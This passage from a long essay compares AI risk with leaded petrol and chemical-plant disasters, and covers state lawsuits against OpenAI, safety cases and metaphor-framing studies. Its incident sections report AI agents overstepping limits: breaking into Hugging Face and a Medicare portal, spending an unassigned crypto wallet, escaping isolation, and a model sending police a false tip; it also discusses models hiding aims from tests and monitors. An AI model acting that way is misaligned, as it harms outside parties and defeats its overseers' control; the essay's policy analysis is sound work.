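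Miller also credits John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, with an earlier comparison of AI failures to leaded petrol. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that repeated testing does not reveal a problem that never occurs in the tests. In one of his examples, somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works, so they never think to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. Engineers similarly tested Ethyl for knock, and it passed. Hayhurst's 27 months of sales were no better as a test, because people were looking for collapsed motorists, not lower scores at school.

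Two of the causes are clearly present in AI. Experts have warned about it, and companies expect to make a lot of money from it. Companies control the research only in part. Outsiders can question a released chatbot as often as they like, and some AI companies, unlike Ethyl, publish their own failures, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But only the companies can see most users' conversations, the training data and unreleased models, which would be the best evidence about slow harm to users or about the next model.

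Lead was also a single substance with a known toxicity, which researchers could measure in blood and which left a record in teeth and ice. "Harm from AI" covers bad medical advice, cyberattacks, lost jobs and possible loss of human control, and people disagree about how likely or serious each is. These differences weaken any proposal to remove AI as governments removed lead. The warning about delay is no weaker, though, because a harm that nobody can measure should take longer to prove.

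Lead also differed from AI in having a substitute, while nothing else does everything AI does. A society that bans a product loses only the product's advantage over the next best alternative. For Ethyl that was perhaps a few cents a gallon, although Howard spoke as if a ban would mean giving up industrial progress altogether. For AI as a whole, the loss would be far larger. But particular features of AI have substitutes. A developer worried about a chatbot's flattery can train a less flattering one, much as a refinery could have added alcohol instead of lead.

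Leaded petrol is also a case where the critics were right. Needleman and Gee mention that the European Environment Agency warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that mobile phones might cause head cancers, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that they probably do not. A rule that withdrew every product under suspicion would have taken away people's phones for nothing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues more generally that a world where people invent petrol, refrigerants and medicines, and sometimes get it wrong, is much better than one where they never try. He makes an exception for gambles that could lose everything, and worries that superintelligence is one. Leaded petrol did terrible damage but was not a gamble of this kind, because people survived to correct it.

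### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot's agreeable, engaging design reinforces delusions and has encouraged users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want OpenAI to change the chatbot and to pay penalties, damages and the profits it made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

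OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect but that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The company also offered to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Texas has brought a separate suit. If the recent measures listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* work, OpenAI has already done more in a few years than Ethyl did in forty. It consulted more than 170 mental-health experts, sends sensitive conversations to more cautious models, and tries to detect which users are minors.

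Officials have also responded faster than they did to leaded petrol, which had been on sale for 50 years before the EPA limited it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 about harmful chatbots and cited at least six deaths. The eight states sued ten months later, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch.

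But suicides and violent delusions are more like the refinery deaths of 1924 than like the slow poisoning of children, because they happen to particular people and newspapers report them. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT can undermine critical thinking. If that is true, the effect on each person might be small and the total effect large, as with the five IQ points. Once nearly everyone used chatbots, researchers would find the effect hard to detect because they would have Kehoe's problem of finding an unexposed group.

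The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). This would shift the burden of proof to the company, which is very close to what the workers' doctor wanted for Ethyl in 1925. Nobody can yet give such an assurance about a highly capable model, so in practice the order would ban the work, though only at OpenAI. Judges may also doubt that laws against misleading consumers allow such an order.

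As Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, the attorneys general acted without waiting for federal rules on AI. Lawsuits are a slow remedy, however, and usually come after the harm. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim that governments have tried against makers of lead paint. Several California cities and counties won a $305 million settlement with this claim in 2019, 41 years after the United States banned lead paint for homes. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar case in 2008.

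### "No data, no market"

An alternative is to test chemicals before they are sold, but much depends on who has to provide the evidence. The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, gives that responsibility to companies under the slogan "no data, no market". The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left existing chemicals on sale and required the EPA to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it.

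| | REACH | US act, before its 2016 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already on sale | Companies had to register them by set deadlines | About 62,000 stayed on sale without new tests |
| New chemicals | Companies must supply data before selling a tonne or more a year | Companies notified the EPA, usually without health data |
| Burden of proof | On the company | On the EPA |
| Results | Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances | In 40 years the EPA required tests on about 200 existing chemicals and restricted five |

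Under the American law, the EPA usually needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests, but that evidence was hard to get without tests. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical's safety before companies can sell it.

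Before REACH passed, the European Commission expected it to cost industry between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion. The Commission also suggested, as an illustration only, that the health benefits might be worth €50 billion over 30 years. Regulators found gaps in many of the files that companies submitted, so registration doesn't guarantee that a chemical has been well studied.

A similar rule for AI could require more data as the number of users rises, as REACH does with tonnage. A developer with a thousand users might have to report very little, while one with a hundred million would have to study its effects on children. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI, because chemists have standard tests for toxicity, while AI researchers have few tests that predict harm outside the laboratory. A company may also change its chatbot every few weeks, whereas a chemical stays the same for decades.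 In the 30 days that American officials may now have with a leading model before release, they could discover that it helps with cyberattacks, but not what a year of conversation does to a lonely teenager, just as even seven months was too short to establish the harm from lead.

Under REACH, companies supply the data, so under a similar rule GM would still have hired Kehoe to provide it. Independent research needs a separate source of money, and the Health Effects Institute in Boston is a good model. Since 1980 it has studied air pollution with funds from both the EPA and vehicle manufacturers, neither of which controls its results. AI companies could help fund a similar body, which would also need access to their models and to usage records with users' names removed.

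Some of that research should begin soon. Patterson had to use mummies to compare people exposed to lead pollution with people who weren't. Schools are adopting chatbots at different times, so researchers can still compare pupils who use them with pupils who don't.

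## Chemical plant accidents and the safety rules that followed

A chemical plant accident can kill thousands of people in one night, whereas leaded petrol harmed children gradually over decades. Engineers use process safety to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at these plants. The analogy treats an AI developer as the operator of a hazardous plant. An accident could hurt people far outside the company, and the company knows much more about the danger than those people or their government do. People who use the analogy usually want governments to require developers to show in advance how they will prevent accidents, and to report near misses.

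Few people directly compare AI developers with chemical companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do so briefly in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they mention the double-walled tanks that hold hazardous chemicals and say that better safeguards could have helped prevent the Bhopal disaster. Most writers choose other industries for comparison. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares developers with nuclear power station operators. Hatz found that researchers also draw on pharmaceuticals and finance.

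The chemical industry has influenced AI more through its methods. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews ten techniques from safety-critical industries. Chemical engineers use several of them, such as the bow tie diagram, which shows an accident's causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

### Bhopal, December 1984

The American company Union Carbide owned most of a subsidiary that made the pesticide Sevin in Bhopal, India. One ingredient was methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that boils at 39°C. There were safer but more expensive ways to make Sevin. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese companies would not store methyl isocyanate in large tanks. At Bhopal, one tank held about 40 tonnes of it.

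On the evening of 2 December, about a tonne of water got into the tank. Water reacts with methyl isocyanate to produce heat and carbon dioxide. The heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces heat faster. As a rule of thumb, the reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature, while the heat escaping through the tank walls increases much more slowly. Past a certain temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the tank can lose it, and engineers call the result a runaway reaction.

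At about 11 p.m. an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure. Around 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way, and poisonous gas spread over the city as people slept. Estimates of how much escaped range from 28 tons to more than 40.

The Bhopal plant had safeguards against this. Fiona Macleod, a chemical engineer, describes them in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal* (2014), and *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives some of the dates.

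| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on filling the tank | Keep it less than half full | More than 80 per cent full |
| Refrigeration | Hold the liquid near 0°C, where it reacts slowly | Shut down in June to save money |
| Temperature gauges | Warn the operators early | Unreliable |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Off for three weeks |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of action for three months, with a pipe missing |
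| Water spray | Wash gas out of the air | Too low to reach the vent |
| Emergency plan for the city | Tell people what to do | None |

The plant was losing money, and its managers were trying to sell it. They had cut staff, training and maintenance, and underestimated the danger of the chemical still in the tanks after the unit that made it closed. The parent company audited the plant's safety in 1982 but did not follow up on its own recommendations. A local journalist had published warnings, and the company had fired union leaders who complained about safety. Macleod thinks many people might have survived if anyone had told them to hold a wet cloth over the mouth and nose and to stay indoors or flee across the wind.

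Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* gives 2,500 to 5,000, while *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives up to 30,000. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first days. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800 and reports estimates of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, a figure based partly on a disputed claim that only 3,000 people had died.

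### Sabotage or a badly washed pipe?

Union Carbide's own inquiry in March 1985 left open the possibility that someone had connected water to the tank by accident, but the company later blamed sabotage. Broughton reports that it named both Sikh extremists and disgruntled employees as possible culprits. According to its consultants, an employee connected a water hose to the tank on purpose. They pointed to a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and signs that someone had altered the logs. The workers on that shift deny this, and Broughton writes that many independent sources have challenged the story.

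India's official investigation concluded that workers were washing out a filter more than a hundred metres away, and that water ran back through the pipes because nobody had inserted a metal plate to block it. That account also has difficulties, because closed valves were in the way and investigators found no water when they drilled into the pipe two months later. Macleod lists two more theories, a slow contamination over several weeks and a worker who connected water instead of nitrogen, and concludes that it is now too late to be sure.

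The company argued in 1985 that nobody can design a plant to withstand deliberate malice. This is a poor excuse, because a working scrubber and flare would have made the disaster less severe no matter who let the water in.

### Flixborough, Seveso and the new rules

Europe had already had two serious chemical accidents. One was at Flixborough, England, in 1974, where workers at a chemical plant removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. They sketched the design in chalk on the workshop floor, and no qualified engineer checked it. The pipe failed two months later, on a Saturday when most of the staff were at home, and the explosion killed 28 people.

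In July 1976 a reactor overheated at a plant near Seveso in northern Italy and released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities about the dioxin.

The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982, and new versions replaced it in 1996 and 2012. The directive sets threshold quantities for dangerous substances. A site above the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Above the upper threshold, the operator must also write a safety report, prepare an emergency plan and tell the neighbours what to do in an accident. Governments inspect the sites, control construction nearby and report major accidents to a shared database. The threshold for methyl isocyanate is 150 kilograms, so the Bhopal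 tank held more than 250 times as much.

An explosion at a Texas plastics plant killed 23 people in 1989, and Congress ordered a national safety standard the next year. The resulting process safety management standard of 1992 covers more than 130 listed chemicals. It requires operators to analyse the hazards of each process and repeat the analysis every five years, to review any change to the plant before making it, and to keep safety equipment in working order. The rule about changes addresses the mistake made at Flixborough. Operators must also investigate near misses that could have caused a catastrophe.

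Many companies analyse hazards with the hazard and operability study, a method that the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the drawings one pipe at a time and applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than". For a nitrogen pipe, "other than" leads the team to ask what would happen if water came through it instead. One of the four theories about Bhopal is that this happened.

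### How three safeguards can fail at once

The team then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. In layers-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed.

Suppose water gets into a tank once every ten years. The operators fail to respond to the temperature alarm one time in ten, the scrubber fails one time in a hundred, and the flare fails one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but the method is the real one:

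0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 releases a year

That is one release in 100,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of one another and of whatever let the water in. Now suppose that for 1 per cent of the time, or about four days a year, all three are out of action together because they depend on the same maintenance budget:

0.1 × (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1) = about 0.001 releases a year

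Four bad days a year make the release a hundred times more likely, so it now happens about once in 1,000 years. Adding a fourth safeguard that fails one time in ten would lengthen the interval only from 990 years to 999 if it depends on the same budget. With a separate budget and staff, the same safeguard would lengthen it to about 9,900 years. At Bhopal the shared cause lasted for months, and during that time the release could be avoided only if water stayed out of the tank.

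*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI developers, who increasingly combine several alignment techniques because no single one is reliable. The "bumpers" proposal depends on the same independence.

### Did the industry or the law make plants safer?

After Bhopal, American chemical companies also promised to regulate themselves. From 1988 their trade association required every member to follow a programme called Responsible Care, with codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996 and found that members were improving more slowly. They blamed the lack of penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

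Their study measured pollution, though, and the evidence on accidents is more favourable. In 2013 Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care had reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69 per cent. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. Self-regulation may therefore work better for dangers that also threaten the company.

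The effect of the legal rules is harder to measure because very large accidents are rare. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* counts only 28 major industrial accidents worldwide between 1981 and 1990. American plants under a related federal programme reported about 150 accidents a year from 2004 to 2013 and about 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. The decline is encouraging, but some plants had closed, and there is no good count from before 1992 for comparison.

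The process safety rules probably helped, but they did not protect people from hazards missing from the list of covered substances, or from managers who relied on the wrong safety statistic. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, examined 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals. More than half involved substances that the rules did not cover. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City, which the 1992 standard did cover. BP's managers had been reassured by a low rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls, which is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

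### Safety frameworks and safety cases for AI

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have written safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each company will apply if a model acquires them. These frameworks work rather like the Seveso thresholds, except that the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it.

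In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare this with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. They argue that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve. Their other cases are the Challenger space shuttle and the Three Mile Island reactor, and Bhopal would fit as well. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases all ended in disaster, so they show how drift happens but not how often it does harm.

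AI companies have also made a promise that resembles the early Responsible Care programme. In September 2026 technology leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed what President Trump called a "morally binding" "constitution" for policing themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. King and Lenox's result gives reason to expect little from such a promise if companies face no consequences for breaking it.

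A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It requires more of a company than a regulator's checklist would, because the company has to explain what could go wrong and why its safeguards would be enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, the simplest argument is that a model is not capable of causing a given harm. As models improve, developers have to argue instead that their controls would stop a capable model from causing it, or that the model would not try to.

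Judith Hackitt, who chaired Britain's safety regulator, wrote in the Bulletin's Bhopal issue that a safety case should be kept up to date and that inspectors should check that things work as it describes. Engineers who wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, assumed it was already safe and missed the hazard that led to a fire that killed 14 people in 2006. An AI developer that has already announced a release date would be tempted to make the same assumption.

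Two sets of rules give the frameworks some legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must maintain a safety framework, submit a report on each model and disclose serious incidents. Deadlines for disclosing incidents range from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Neither set of rules requires a developer to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, so both resemble the lower tier of the Seveso directive more than a British safety case.

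### Safeguards off during testing

OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 has much in common with the table for Bhopal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test ran without the protections on the company's public products and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning. The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in July did not understand its significance. Anthropic's standard safeguards were also absent from the tests in which its models entered other organisations' systems.

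Union Carbide's managers were saving money, whereas AI developers remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. But in both cases people treated something as less dangerous because it was not in normal production. A rule that applied only to models on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, just as a rule that applied only to working chemical units would not have covered a storage tank.

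### Eighty days to find out

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data after a government website refused it access. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it.

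The two cases with the best-documented dates involve different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline of how an OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurer. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on random web pages.

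| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company knew | By 12 August, 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company told those affected | 10 September, after 29 more days | 7 October, after 9 more days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The police called their two-month wait "unacceptable". OpenAI said it spent its 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to a public mailbox, where nobody read it for about a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

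Little came of either incident. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam. They were near misses, which an American chemical plant must start investigating within 48 hours. SB 53 would probably not cover them, because its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Even if it did, the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI would have missed that deadline and Anthropic would have met it, but in both cases most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident, so a duty to monitor models during testing would have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

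OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training and testing, and now discloses incidents more regularly. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that any employee can now flag a case, though technical staff decide whether to publish it. The company gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). That is sensible for research, but outsiders cannot work out a failure rate from cases chosen for their novelty. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them.

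Companies have legal reasons to say little. Australia's task force is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and a nonprofit is suing OpenAI over Hugging Face. Airlines faced the same problem, and *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends adopting two of aviation's solutions for AI by separating reporting from liability and keeping accident investigators independent of both companies and regulators. The Chemical Safety Board would be a suitable model for independent investigation. Legal protection should probably cover near misses inside a company but not failure to warn an outsider whose system a model has entered. Seveso's residents needed to know about the dioxin at once, whatever the legal consequences for the company.

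### What engineers know about valves

Process safety rests on knowledge that AI developers do not have. Chemical engineers know what poison a tank holds and how much, and they can estimate how far the gas would spread in a leak. At Bhopal, the gas reached about seven kilometres. Engineers also have failure rates for equipment, so an estimate that a valve fails one time in a hundred may be based on decades of records. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) mentions a handbook of reliability data for offshore equipment that dates back to 1981.

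An AI developer who wrote that a safeguard would fail "one time in a hundred" would mostly be guessing. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack computer systems in one test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. That factor is a weak basis for a layers-of-protection calculation because it comes from one kind of task and the next model may behave differently. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also warn that models may recognise test questions as tests. A hundred successful tests are therefore much stronger evidence about a valve, which cannot recognise a test, than about a model.

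A misaligned model that hid its aims during testing would be more like the saboteur in Union Carbide's account than like an equipment failure. Hackitt concedes that safety cases cannot stop deliberate sabotage, but says they can limit its consequences. That still applies to AI, as long as the model cannot reach the safeguards. OpenAI's agents got past the isolation meant to contain them, so a developer has to assume that a capable model may attack the safeguards as well as cause harm directly.

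These differences mean that the chemical industry's numbers cannot be applied to AI, but its simplest principle still largely applies. The engineer Trevor Kletz put it as "what you don't have, can't leak". If a plant keeps no large stock of methyl isocyanate, its operators do not need to know how often the scrubber fails. The AI equivalent is to withhold a dangerous ability or connection instead of relying on a monitor to catch its misuse. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. But some of the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were not supposed to have internet access either, and they got online through a shared software service that had it.

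## Whether these comparisons change opinion and policy

American officials often invoke the Manhattan Project, but that doesn't show that the comparison changes public opinion or policy. It might, or officials might choose a policy for other reasons and add the comparison afterwards.

Researchers can test how an analogy affects public opinion by giving different wording to randomly chosen groups. Claims about its effect on officials depend on records of who said what and when, because researchers can't repeat a cabinet meeting with a different analogy.

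### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind concern crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups saw the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. When asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The rest wanted to look for causes or make improvements, for example to schools and jobs. Most students said the statistics were the most influential part of the text, and only 15 named the metaphor.

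The psychologists then changed only one word, calling crime a "beast" or a "virus", and still found a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap disappeared when participants instead thought of a synonym for one of the words and then read a text that contained neither, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. When the metaphor opened the text, 40 per cent of the beast group chose to find out more about police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group, but there was no such difference when it came at the end. An early metaphor may therefore affect how people interpret the facts that follow.

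*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of measures instead of suggesting their own. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) tested the list format four times, once in the Netherlands and three times in the United States. It added a neutral text, in which crime was simply "a problem", and in some versions removed other phrases that might reinforce the metaphor.

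The researchers found no effect of describing crime as a beast or a virus in any of the four experiments. The first three were too small to rule out a weak effect, so they ran the last with 1,026 people. Participants ranked five measures against crime, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral text. In two of the experiments, participants also gave their views before reading the text. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

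Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), where they blamed one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch schemes. In 2011 people had rated these schemes as slightly closer to enforcement than to social reform, but by 2014 a new group rated them as closer to reform. When the psychologists reclassified that answer and combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0 per cent of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of the virus group. Under the old classification, the virus metaphor seemed to make people keener on enforcement. The new ratings justified the change, but the result is fragile because reclassifying one answer reverses it.

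They avoided the problem in a further experiment by offering only two options, more police patrols or better education.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014, Steen's largest, first choices under the old classification | 1,026, a third of whom read the neutral text | 53% | 55% |
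| 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written that a metaphor could change opinion by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the two-option experiment, that gap was 22 points, nearly three times the metaphor's effect.

### About four people in a hundred

Single experiments can mislead in either direction, so a meta-analysis that combines many of them is a better guide. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants. It included only studies with a neutral version for comparison, which excluded the original crime experiments.

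The average effect was 0.11, measured as the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If opinion on a policy is evenly split, an effect of that size means about four people in a hundred change their minds. Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.04, or fewer than two people in a hundred. Texts built around a metaphorical idea, such as an account of an election as a contest of strategy, had an effect of 0.22, or nearly nine people in a hundred. The effect was larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and the researchers found no reliable effect on what people intended to do.

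Even these figures may be slightly too high. The average was 0.13 in journal articles but 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, which suggests that striking results are more likely to appear in journals. But the metaphors tested in experiments may be weaker than the ones politicians use. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 works, found that scholars who analyse real political language study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do.

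A historical comparison also differs from a one-word metaphor because it usually brings new information. Calling crime a beast gives the reader no new facts about Addison. Someone who reads that the makers of leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research on its safety learns something about how companies can behave, and may reasonably become more suspicious of AI companies. The crime experiments tested framing effects, which are changes in judgement caused by the description alone when the facts stay the same, so they cannot show how much a full argument of that kind persuades people.

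### Experiments on AI

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and included an experiment about an AI arms race. Some participants read a short article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and saw a quotation from either Elon Musk on the danger or Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's good. A control group read no article.

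Participants then rated how much they agreed with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China. Only the group that had read Musk's warning clearly preferred cooperation. The other groups supported both about equally, and many people apparently saw no conflict between the policies. Race framing is therefore a weak argument against cooperation unless the speaker also explains why a country can't do both.

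*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard before and after an event where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction and then joined a discussion. The survey can measure how far the audience's views moved, but it had no control group and cannot separate the effect of any one comparison from the rest of the event. The survey itself also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, in a question about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside them.

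None of these studies tests comparisons of AI with the Manhattan Project, alchemy or the chemical industry. A good test would randomly assign people to four groups and give everyone the same facts about AI. Three of the groups would also each get a different comparison. Researchers would then ask all four groups about a crash programme, a treaty and stricter safety rules. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, they would need about 1,300 people in each group, or 5,200 in all. If the true effect were 0.04, they would need almost 10,000 in each.

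Such an experiment would have to account for the opinions people already hold. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented people in seven countries with rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where race framing might seem most natural. People who thought AI was risky also supported regulation more. A comparison that made AI seem riskier might therefore increase support for regulation, but this correlation alone doesn't prove that it would.

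### Tools, brains and fairy godmothers

People also make their own comparisons. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and their sample matched the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. They removed answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot, which left about 11,800. A computer grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 main metaphors.

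The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain (10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each), and a computer (7 per cent). Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI with a teacher or friend and less likely to compare it with a computer. The share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34 per cent. The metaphors also made AI seem warmer over time, but slightly less competent.

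The researchers then checked whether the metaphors predicted people's trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The choice of metaphor accounted for another 3 per cent, and its warmth, competence and human qualities for 6 per cent more. The pattern for willingness to use AI was similar. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and the 57 who called it a thief trusted it less. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so, as Cheng and colleagues note, the results cannot show whether the metaphor influenced trust or the reverse.

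None of the 20 main metaphors is a historical episode. About a tenth of the answers fitted none of the 20, so a few people may have mentioned the atomic bomb. The question was also about how AI works, not how governments should treat it. Even so, the people who compare AI to the Manhattan Project seem to be mostly officials and commentators. If the comparison has much effect, it is probably on them.

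### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, makes the fullest case that analogies change officials' decisions. Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials to study the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. He argued that analogies help leaders define the problem, judge what is at stake, and choose between options by suggesting which would work, which would be right and which would be dangerous.

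Munich, the standard warning against concessions to an aggressor, gave a reason to fight in Vietnam but little guidance on how. Dien Bien Phu, where the French lost in 1954, suggested that the Americans would lose too. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pressed this comparison, but his colleagues rejected it. Korea suggested that the United States could save a southern ally from a communist north, but that going too far might bring in China, as it had in 1950. Khong concluded that Korea influenced President Johnson most, because it explains both why he intervened and why he rejected heavier bombing and full mobilisation.

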